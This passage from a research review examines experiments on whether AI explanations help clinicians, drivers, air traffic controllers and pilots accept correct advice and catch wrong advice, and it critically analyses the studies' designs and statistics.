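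Average accuracy is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. Suppose software is right about 80% of patients, and physicians working alone are right about 60%. Anything that makes the physicians follow the software more often will probably raise their average accuracy, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. Researchers therefore have to look separately at the cases where the software is wrong, but some studies include none. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants received only correct advice, so the study can't show whether explanations help people notice an error.

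### Heat maps of a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Participants read short case descriptions (vignettes) that included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether heart failure, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause of the respiratory failure.

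In six of the vignettes, participants also saw a model's score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis. Half of the participants also saw a Grad-CAM heat map whenever a score was above 50. The model was reasonably accurate in three of these vignettes, and the team deliberately biased it in the other three. Each participant saw one of three biases, which are listed in a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah. The biased model gave a high score for heart failure to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, for pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over, or for COPD whenever the team had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Participants did not know whether the model they were seeing was biased.

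Clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.0 points with them. That 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant, though the experiment can't rule out a small benefit. The biased model gave its ordinary scores for two of the three diagnoses. Since the registered measure of accuracy counts all three, the harm to the biased diagnosis may have been greater than the average suggests.

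The team produced the age bias by training a network to predict age from X-rays and presenting its output as a pneumonia score. The fault was visible in the heat maps, which highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

To use such a map, a clinician has to realise that the model relied on the bright area, that bone is irrelevant to pneumonia, and that they should therefore disregard the score. They also have to rule out that the map is just imprecise, as Grad-CAM's coarse maps often are. The students in the husky experiment had an easier task, because they could compare several predictions and only had to judge the classifier. Jabbour's participants saw three biased cases, one at a time, while trying to diagnose a patient. The filter would have been even harder to notice, because it alters the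 whole image.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased models, although nobody had shown that they do. This experiment is evidence against relying on heat maps to reduce that harm, at least when clinicians have no special training in reading them.

### Convincing reasons for a wrong label

Written explanations are easier to understand than heat maps, but this can make a wrong answer more convincing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 623 people who had no medical background. After a short tutorial, participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. They also saw the output of a classifier that was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two.

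The team randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. One showed only the classifier's label and confidence. The others added a Grad-CAM map, three similar photographs with the same label, or a short list of reasons in plain language.

Those reasons came from GPT-4V, a separate model that accepts images and text. The team sent it each photograph with the classifier's label, but no information about how the classifier had reached that label. The reasons were therefore not a faithful account of the classifier, however sensible they seemed. GPT-4V was told to explain the reason for the diagnosis even when the label was wrong. For example, when the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". According to the team, GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it often cited ones that were only partly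 present or hard to see.

The table shows how advice changed the accuracy of the lay participants, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM map added | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs added | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons added | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

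Here, every display that helped people more when the classifier was right also harmed them more when it was wrong. An explanation that helped people tell good advice from bad would improve the first column without making the second worse. These explanations seem to have changed how much people followed the classifier without making them better at choosing when to follow it.

Written reasons still gave the best average because the classifier was usually right. If it is right in a share p of cases, the average change in accuracy is

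p × gain when right − (1 − p) × loss when wrong

For written reasons and p = 10/12, this gives about 7.7 points, as in the table. If the gains and losses stayed the same, written reasons would do better on average than the bare label only when the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. At 50%, written reasons would lower accuracy by 3.9 points, and the bare label would lower it by 3.0. These estimates are rough, because people might trust a classifier less if it were wrong that often.

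The average also gives every mistake the same weight, although a missed melanoma could be fatal. Nearly all the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points across the four displays. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which was not significant. Someone using such a tool at home would mostly gain reassurance about harmless moles.

Xu and colleagues tested the cases where the classifier was right and those where it was wrong separately, and found that written reasons had no significant effect on either group compared with the bare label. But the gap between the two groups was 11.3 points wider with written reasons, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if there were no real effect.

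The quality of the written reasons mattered surprisingly little. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis. When the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, written reasons raised accuracy by 11.7 points more than heat maps and 9.2 points more than similar photographs. When the classifier was wrong, people given written reasons were also worse at judging how likely their own answers were to be right.

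*Nature Medicine* published a version of the study under a different title in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, gives the same main results for that version: a gain of about 13% when the AI was right and a loss of about 21% when it was wrong.

### Physicians and medical students

The same team gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin disease, choosing from hundreds of conditions. Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. The classifier was right in about 79% of cases, and its advice raised the physicians' accuracy by 21.5 percentage points.

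Physicians improved by 25.8 points with the bare prediction and by 17.7 with written reasons. The 8.1-point difference was not significant and could easily be due to chance. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. The averages in this experiment fit that claim, but they don't show that explanations made the physicians perform worse.

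When the classifier was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians' expertise protected them from wrong advice. This is hard to judge from accuracy, though, because the physicians' accuracy was already too low to fall much. A physician who wrongly suspects psoriasis and then switches to the classifier's equally wrong diagnosis of eczema has accepted bad advice, but still scores zero. The lay participants started from about 70% and had only two options, so those who followed wrong advice were much more likely to be giving up a correct answer. Counting how many physicians adopted the classifier's wrong diagnosis would have been a better test.

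The team gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task. The team classed participants as deferential if they were right on at least some of the cases the classifier got right and on none of the cases it got wrong. After adjusting for other differences, the team found that the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. This comparison is more informative because both groups saw the same photographs and their accuracy could fall equally far.

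But the definition of deference doesn't separate following the classifier's advice from independently making the same mistakes. A physician could ignore the classifier completely, misdiagnose the two or three difficult cases on which it was also wrong, and still count as deferential. Someone who knows more dermatology is less likely to count as deferential than someone who knows less, even if both give the advice the same weight. Deferential lay people were also less accurate before they saw any advice, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the rest, but part of that difference follows from the definition.

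Expertise probably helps. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. This fits the results from lay participants well, but the experiment did not test what the physicians were thinking. Some of them may also have paid little attention to the explanations.

#### Seeing the advice first

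Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the advice. In one arrangement, participants first answered without the advice, then saw it and could change their answer. In the other, they saw the advice together with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden.

Final accuracy was almost the same whether or not the advice came first. It differed by 0.5 points for lay people and 2 points for physicians, and neither difference was significant. The share of deferential lay participants was 8.4 points higher on average when the advice came first, but this was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, when the advice came with written reasons.

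That last figure comes from splitting the physicians into eight groups of about 19, so a difference of 19 points is three or four physicians. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, is a plausible explanation and fits the direction of the results, but this experiment is weak evidence that the order matters much for physicians. Research on diagnostic software, cited in the radiology study below, even found that suggestions improved accuracy more when physicians saw them before forming a first hypothesis.

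### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The most favourable results come from radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short text and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed each diagnosis as free text.

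A control group worked without AI. The other three groups saw advice from GPT-4, which produced both the diagnosis and the explanation, unlike the classifier in the skin study. The standard format gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The third gave one diagnosis with stated reasoning, after GPT-4 was prompted to explain it step by step.

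Radiologists who saw the AI's stated reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gains were 5.0 points with the standard output and 2.5 points with the list, and neither was statistically significant. Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher with the stated reasoning than with the standard output, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

#### Better explanations or better advice?

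Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it stated its reasoning and in 15 with the standard output. When it gave a list, its first choice was right in 13. Radiologists who saw the stated reasoning therefore received better advice as well as a longer explanation.

With only 20 cases, correct advice on one extra case can raise a group's average considerably. If 90% of radiologists got that case right with correct advice and none did with wrong advice, the average would rise by 4.5 points, more than half of the lead over the standard output. The true effect was probably smaller, since some radiologists would have rejected the wrong advice.

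Spitzer and colleagues tried several ways of separating these effects:

- After they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the odds of a right answer were about 1.7 times as high with stated reasoning as with the standard output. This was significant.
- They adjusted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar differences, and report a lead of 7.0 points over the standard output, no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The paper attaches the same figure to a comparison with the control group, so one of these is presumably a mistake.
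- When they adjusted for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts, the lead over the control group shrank from 12.2 to 4.6 points, and the lead over the standard output to 2.5. This adjustment may remove some of the real effect, because stated reasoning works partly by giving people more to read and think about.
- They also kept only the cases on which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Stated reasoning then had no significant effect. Accuracy was 94.0% with it, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the standard output and 77.6% without AI.

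The last comparison removes the difference in advice most directly, but it leaves much less data. The reported percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, and accuracy was so high that GPT-4 must have been right on most of them, so the comparison gives little information about wrong advice. Together, the analyses make it likely that stated reasoning helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

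#### How often radiologists followed wrong advice

Spitzer and colleagues also counted how often a radiologist's answer matched GPT-4's. For the list, they counted matches with the first diagnosis.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Standard output | List of five | Stated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
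| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis about 30% of the time, whether they saw the reasoning or the standard output without it, so the reasoning did not help them reject wrong advice. The paper concludes that explaining a diagnosis helps physicians identify and correct errors, but the figures support this only in comparison with the list.

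It did make them more likely to accept a right diagnosis that came with a faulty explanation. This improves accuracy, but it is odd, because a radiologist who noticed the error would have good reason to doubt the diagnosis. The radiologists may have missed the errors or recognised the right diagnosis for other reasons. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the groups, so almost anything that made radiologists agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

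The 80% figure for the list is striking because physicians routinely use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so a reader stops looking for other possibilities. That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. The radiologists' attachment to the first diagnosis seems to have mattered at least as much.

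These percentages are based on few errors. The groups saw four wrong diagnoses with stated reasoning, five with the standard output and seven with the list. The cases were not all the same, and some wrong diagnoses are much more tempting than others. A radiologist's answer can also match GPT-4's because both made the same mistake independently. The difference between 30% and 80% is probably too large to explain in these ways, but smaller differences are weak evidence.

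### Wrong explanations for ordinary advice

An explanation can also lead someone to reject good advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The explanation lists the ten factors that most affected the recommended dose, such as a recent blood glucose reading, with the direction and size of each effect. It uses a method related to the Shapley value that also scores pairs of features, so it can show that a high glucose reading matters more when the last dose was small.

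Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the network's dose, and finally with the dose and the explanation. At least a week separated the stages. The team compared the clinicians' choices with those of three specialists.

| | Alone | With the dose | With dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the specialists' dose, in units | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
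| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The clinicians improved significantly from the first stage to the last, but the improvement from adding the explanation was not significant. They all went through the stages in the same order, so some of the overall improvement may be due to practice. The four junior clinicians, with one to three years of experience, improved significantly, while the four senior ones hardly changed.

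In ten further cases, He and colleagues replaced the explanations with false ones without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the factors and their effects, so a factor might appear with another factor's effect, and experts checked that the results made no medical sense. The screen still showed the network's dose. The explanations now helped less and in some cases did harm, especially for junior clinicians.

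This shows that the clinicians read the explanations and that the content affected them. It is less clear that the false explanations led to worse doses, because the team's measure of benefit combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who became less confident after seeing a nonsensical explanation may have been right to do so, but would get a lower score. The study also had only eight people and ten cases, so the result is only a first indication.

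The normal explanations in this study have a further problem, because the team had adjusted the explanation method until its output agreed better with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's insulin dose before lunch had fallen from 6 units to 3, and blood glucose after lunch had risen. The original explanation presented this combination as a reason for a lower dose. Doctors considered that wrong, so the team added a rule that made the explanation present it as a reason for a higher one. The rule changed the explanation but not the network. If the network did respond in the wrong direction, the new explanation would be more plausible but less faithful, and would hide an error that a clinician ought to know about.

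### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because their participants differed. Lay participants had no independent way to decide whether an uneven mole was suspicious, so they relied on GPT-4V's description of it as evidence. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows masses in the liver can look at the scan and knows what else could cause them. Experience helps less when the explanation takes an unfamiliar form. Jabbour's participants knew that pneumonia affects the lungs, but many would not have known what a coloured patch over a collarbone implied about a neural network.

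Even among specialists, the average benefit of explanations is small. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with a classifier's prediction and 82.7% when an explanation accompanied it. Thirty-four improved with the explanation, but 20 got worse. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate without help, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a saliency map, but the gain from adding the map was not significant. Neither result shows how the specialists did when the advice was wrong.

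The tasks also differed in how easily people could notice a mistake. GPT-4's reasoning for the radiologists mostly discussed facts in the patient's description, which a reader could check line by line. A heat map contains no argument to check this way. The skin study's written reasons included specific claims, but the participants could check them only against the same ambiguous photograph.

The kind of error also matters, because an absurd recommendation is easier to reject than a plausible one, with or without an explanation. The biased model in Jabbour's study made medically reasonable mistakes, since pneumonia is common in people over 80. Participants in all these experiments also saw only a handful of wrong outputs, so they had little chance to learn what the system's mistakes looked like. A physician who used one product for a year might learn to recognise its mistakes, or might stop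 checking the product's output.

All of the larger experiments used vignettes or photographs instead of real patients. The physicians in the skin study were given no medical history and could not touch the skin or order a biopsy, which may explain much of their low accuracy. In a clinic they could use any of these to check a doubtful diagnosis. But the experiments also made errors unusually common. GPT-4 and the skin classifier got between a sixth and a third of their first-choice diagnoses wrong, and the biased X-ray model was unreliable by design. If a hospital's software were wrong about one patient in a hundred, a busy physician would have much less reason to stay alert. The system from He and colleagues has been in use at a Shanghai hospital since December 2022, but they too measured its effect on clinicians with records of past cases.

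The language models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024. Current models are far more accurate, so they give wrong advice less often, which is the most direct way to protect patients from it. The remaining errors may be harder to catch, because they will tend to be in cases that physicians also find difficult, and newer models can probably write better arguments for their wrong answers.

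## Do explanations help drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers intervene correctly?

Someone overseeing a moving car may have two or three seconds to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it, whereas a physician can usually look at a scan again before acting on advice. Intervening correctly means taking over when the system is about to fail and leaving it alone when it isn't. Few experiments measure this, and in most, participants report how safe they felt or how much they trusted the system.

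### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the timeline of the crash from the car's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

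| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Nothing, because it did not expect her to enter the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed she was standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Assumed she was standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | Predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane |
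| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed she was standing still |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency, but held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The operator had been streaming a video on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact and needed about 2 seconds of full braking to stop, so an operator watching the road would have had about 1.9 seconds after the curve to see the woman and press the pedal in time to stop.

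An explanation would have had to fit into that time. For most of the final six seconds, a screen that accurately displayed the system's classifications would have shown a vehicle or an unknown object outside the car's path. That might have reassured an operator who glanced at it, and an operator already watching the road could see the woman without it. The constant changes of label were a better clue, because they showed that the system could not reliably identify the object. But working that out from a screen could easily have taken the whole 1.9 seconds.

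An early alarm would have helped the operator more than an explanation. Uber's system gave no alert when it detected the emergency, and it held back braking because the company worried about false alarms. Even an alarm at that moment would have come too late, because an operator who took one second to react would have started braking about 0.2 seconds before impact.

### Messages from the car

In an early experiment on such messages, *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues asked 64 university students to drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The students steered, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead", a third both pieces of information in one sentence, and a fourth nothing.

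The paper concludes that drivers were safest when they heard both what the car was doing and why. That conclusion rests on one of six measures, the number of times a driver ran over the edge of the road. Drivers did this 1.06 times on average with the full message and 2.81 times with "Car is braking" alone. The other five measures (collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic-light violations and driving time) did not differ significantly. With six independent measures, the chance that at least one reaches the 1% significance level by luck is about 6%. The drivers also never had to decide whether to override the car, since it braked only for real hazards.

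The paper also reports that the full message made drivers anxious. The printed scores are hard to reconcile with this, because the group reported to have felt worst has the highest score on a scale where higher means more positive.

#### Wrong explanations for good driving

In a more recent online experiment, *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the explanation is wrong. They showed 232 people short videos of a simulated self-driving car. The participants' average age was under 24, and some were undergraduates who took part for course credit. Each person saw nine scenes, each in three versions with the same correct driving but different explanations. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, it might say so, say it was braking for a cyclist, or say it was merging right because of a cyclist.

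| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car, 0 to 10 | Confidence in its driving, 0 to 10 | Would rely on the car rather than take control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.59 | 5.16 | 37% |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.48 | 3.68 | 24% |
| Wrong action, wrong reason | 2.71 | 2.84 | 16% |

People therefore noticed the errors and trusted the car less. Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when the announced action would have caused an accident if the car had carried it out. The lay participants in the skin-cancer experiment did much worse with misleading reasons, probably because they couldn't check a claim about a mole as easily as a claim about a cyclist.

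Whether the loss of confidence was justified depends on how the explanation is produced. If it reports what the car's perception system detected, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is a good reason to worry about the driving. If a separate program writes the text, the mistake may have nothing to do with how the car drives, and a passenger who grabs the wheel could make a safe situation dangerous. As described earlier, the reasons some current driving models write have little influence on the path the car takes. The experiment has no scenes of the car driving badly, so it can't show whether a correct explanation would have led people to take control when they should.

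Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, gave 39 people three four-minute rides in a virtual-reality simulator. On one ride, the car gave vague explanations, such as calling a cyclist a "vehicle", which hid every error in its perception. On the other two, its explanations were specific. On one of these rides, 1 of the 22 explanations was wrong. On the other, 12 of 24 were wrong, including a claim that a green traffic light was switched off. None of the errors affected the driving.

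| Rating, 1 to 7 | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers felt about as safe with vague explanations as with specific ones that were nearly always right. One said that the car seemed to understand its surroundings better when it used general words. The vague explanations reassured passengers by hiding mistakes, which may suit a passenger who has no controls but would deprive a safety driver of a warning. Omeiza and colleagues recognise this difference, and suggest that operators could use information about such mistakes to decide when to take control. The passengers in their study could not take control, so the last row of the table records only how much they wanted to.

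*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) treats reported trust, the intention to hand over control, actual use and understanding of the system's limits as separate measures. It cites a study of passengers negotiating with a car, in which some rated the car well but tried to get around its refusal to speed. Passengers' satisfaction therefore doesn't necessarily show that they rely on the car appropriately.

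#### Taking over when the car asks

Some cars drive themselves under limited conditions and ask the driver to take over when those conditions end. In *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), 64 drivers in a simulator received such requests through either a basic display or one with explanations. The explanations did not significantly shorten drivers' response times, whether the takeover was planned or unexpected. With explanations, drivers steered more steadily after taking over, with 58% less deviation in steering angle and 46% less in sideways speed. They also reported much higher trust.

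Steadier steering after a takeover request is better evidence of a practical benefit than ratings are, because a driver who swerves after taking over may cause a crash. But the car had already requested the takeover, whereas the operator in Tempe had to notice the danger before any alert. Steadier steering doesn't show that explanations help with that. The 2026 study suggests that the explanations may have helped drivers calibrate their trust. That would require trust to fall when the system is unreliable, but the study reports that trust rose in every phase of the drive.

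A car can also help by asking the driver to take over earlier. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* proposes that the car plan ahead while driving, so it can predict a handover and give the driver notice with a spoken explanation. The team tried this with 23 drivers in a simulator. If the car can predict the handover a minute ahead, the driver has time to listen to the explanation, but the car can't give notice of a hazard it has misclassified.

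### Remote operators

Unlike safety drivers, remote operators see the road only through cameras and a data link, which makes their task harder. But they may have more time if the car has stopped and is waiting for help. Explanations might be useful then. For example, an operator could learn that the car is waiting because it has classified a plastic bag as a rock.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether explanations help remote operators intervene correctly. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) identifies and evaluates the information that operators need for remote driving and assistance, but does not test whether explanations improve their decisions.

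*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) studied 25 trainees who drove cars remotely for about 14,300 kilometres in Las Vegas, with a safety driver on board. It analysed the cases in which the safety driver had to step in because the trainee had not reacted, or had reacted inappropriately. These cases are direct evidence of failed oversight on real roads. Researchers could adapt this method to compare how often such interventions occur with and without explanations, though they would have to be frequent enough to reveal a difference.

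### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers often have minutes rather than seconds to act, so explanations should be more likely to help them. Two European projects, MAHALO and ARTIMATION, tested explanations on conflicts, where two or more aircraft are on course to come too close.

#### MAHALO

Westin, Borst and colleagues report the MAHALO experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. A few weeks before the main test, the controllers solved 36 conflicts by hand. The team used these solutions to produce two kinds of advice, one matching the individual controller's habits and the other matching the group's. A third kind came from a system that searched for the best solution regardless of anyone's habits.

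The team also varied how much the display explained. The simplest display showed only a line for the proposed new heading. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The fullest added a sentence giving the chosen solution and the intended distance between the aircraft. Every controller worked through each of two conflicts nine times, once for every combination of advice and display.

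More explanation had no significant overall effect on whether controllers accepted the advice, how quickly they responded, how well they said they understood it, or any of the other measures. The trend was towards less acceptance and agreement. Westin and colleagues suggest that the fuller displays helped controllers see when the advice differed from their own preferences. They argue that an explanation should help a controller make an informed decision, which may well be to reject the advice.

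Some results fit this account. The team split controllers into two groups by how close their usual separation between aircraft was to the distance in the optimised advice. In one Italian scenario, when shown the fullest explanation, the closer group typically left the planned distance unchanged, while the other group typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. But seven measures, four scenarios and three displays allow 84 such comparisons. The paper reports 11 as significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

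If the account is right, explanations helped controllers distinguish advice they liked from advice they didn't, but the advice they liked wasn't necessarily the safe advice. The experiment included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether explanations help controllers catch an error.

Rejecting advice is also poor evidence that a controller has found something wrong with it. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, followed up an earlier project in which controllers sometimes rejected their own previous solutions because they believed a machine had produced them. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control systems*, controllers in MAHALO were open to using the system but reluctant to accept its proposals without inspecting them first, which is sensible if there is time to inspect them.

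#### ARTIMATION

The ARTIMATION project tested explanations that take longer to read. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues recruited 21 people. About half were experts, mostly instructors, and the rest were students near the end of their training. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly alters and recombines candidate solutions and keeps mostly the best. A genetic algorithm is not a learned model, but with either, controllers must judge a solution they did not devise.

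The first display showed only the proposed routes and instructions. The second added a heat map of the routes the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red. The third, a storyboard, presented the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest safe moment to act. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the display for 30 to 60 seconds and then drew their own solution.

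| Display | Experts' understanding of how the advice arose, 1 to 5 | Students' understanding, 1 to 5 | Experts who preferred it | Students who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 4.0 | 4.4 | 11 | 6 |
| Heat map | 3.5 | 4.1 | 0 | 3 |
| Storyboard | 3.2 | 3.7 | 0 | 1 |

The explanations did not make participants feel that they understood the advice better. Among the experts, the differences were not significant, but across all participants the plain solution scored significantly higher than the storyboard on a combined measure of understanding. Experts preferred the plain solution because it was simple and let them decide faster. Some participants worried that the heat map covered important information on the radar screen and that the storyboard could distract controllers from other traffic.

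These objections are serious because an urgent conflict alert may leave a controller only a minute or two, and 60 seconds with a storyboard would use up much of that. The experiment was also easier than real work in that participants had only one conflict to solve.

Hurter and colleagues mainly report ratings, brain activity and interviews. They don't report whether explanations made the solutions that participants drew safer, or how often participants caught bad advice. Experts' brain activity suggested a more favourable reaction to the storyboard than they later described, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students agreed with the heat-map advice more often than experts did and rated all the displays more favourably. They were also more likely to doubt their own plan when the advice differed from it. If a student gives up a good plan for worse advice, they intervene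 less correctly, even if they like the display.

Neither project therefore shows that explanations led controllers to accept more good advice or reject more bad advice. In ARTIMATION, the experts also did not like the system better with explanations.

### Pilots

Evidence from cockpits is even scarcer. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) studied how AI support affects pilots' choice of diversion airport. In one scenario, the system recommended Hanover, which the company also preferred, although traffic made it a poor choice. Without AI, one of eight pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic. Six of eight did so with recommendations, and four of eight and three of eight did so with two other forms of AI support.

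The difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but the groups were so small that the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly less risk with recommendations to 39 times as much. The study still suggests that a recommendation can cause the error the pilot is there to prevent.

The paper distinguishes recommendations from support for "forward" reasoning, in which pilots work from the situation towards a decision instead of starting with a proposed answer. It suggests that forward reasoning helped pilots think of factors the system didn't consider, such as the traffic. The paper doesn't test explanations, because it doesn't compare the same recommendation with and without a reason. An explanation that listed only the factors the system had considered might not have reminded pilots of the traffic.

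### Before and after the event

Explanations that are too slow for live use may still be useful at other times. The ARTIMATION controllers thought the more detailed displays would suit planning, training and debriefing. Experts had noticed that the algorithm tended to change the routes of only a few aircraft, whereas they often spread the changes to avoid penalising one flight too heavily. A controller who learned this in training could recognise such a solution at once during a shift. Two participants warned against introducing these tools too early, because trainees might copy the algorithm before developing their own strategies.

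The Tempe investigators had months, rather than seconds, to study the same information, and they found faults that no operator could have diagnosed on the road. Each time the system gave the woman a new label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating a moving person as a new object with no history. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber later changed both.

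Investigators could also check accounts against other records. The operator said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no interaction. Records from her phone showed that a video was playing. Tests by Volvo and others suggested that the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

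The investigators relied on a log of the system's classifications and predictions, not on an explanation generated afterwards. A model that goes straight from camera images to a path may not produce either, so investigators would need its saved inputs and exact version to rerun it. Extra time helps investigators only if they can test an explanation against the system involved in the crash.

Evidence is missing on whether studying explanations during training improves later decisions. The ARTIMATION participants only gave their opinions on this. An experiment could train two groups of controllers on the same past conflicts, one with explanations and one without, then give both a mixture of safe and unsafe advice under normal time pressure.

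## When does an explanation let a person catch an error, and what else does?

Most of the experiments with clinicians, drivers and controllers were small, and their results differ. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles to estimate how much explanations help on average. In each study, participants made decisions that were either right or wrong. Haag compared the groups by the standardised mean difference:

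g = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, and dividing by it puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. If people get 70% of decisions right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.09 means explanations raise the average to 70.9%.

Haag found about the same. Adding explanations to AI advice gave a g of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). Advice and explanations together gave 0.52 compared with no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. Even 0.09 may be too high, because studies at low risk of bias (from flaws such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting) gave only 0.05, which was not significant, while those at high risk gave 0.28. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

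As in the skin-cancer experiment, an average can hide gains when the AI is right and losses when it is wrong. The pooled figure therefore depends partly on how often the researchers let the AI be wrong.

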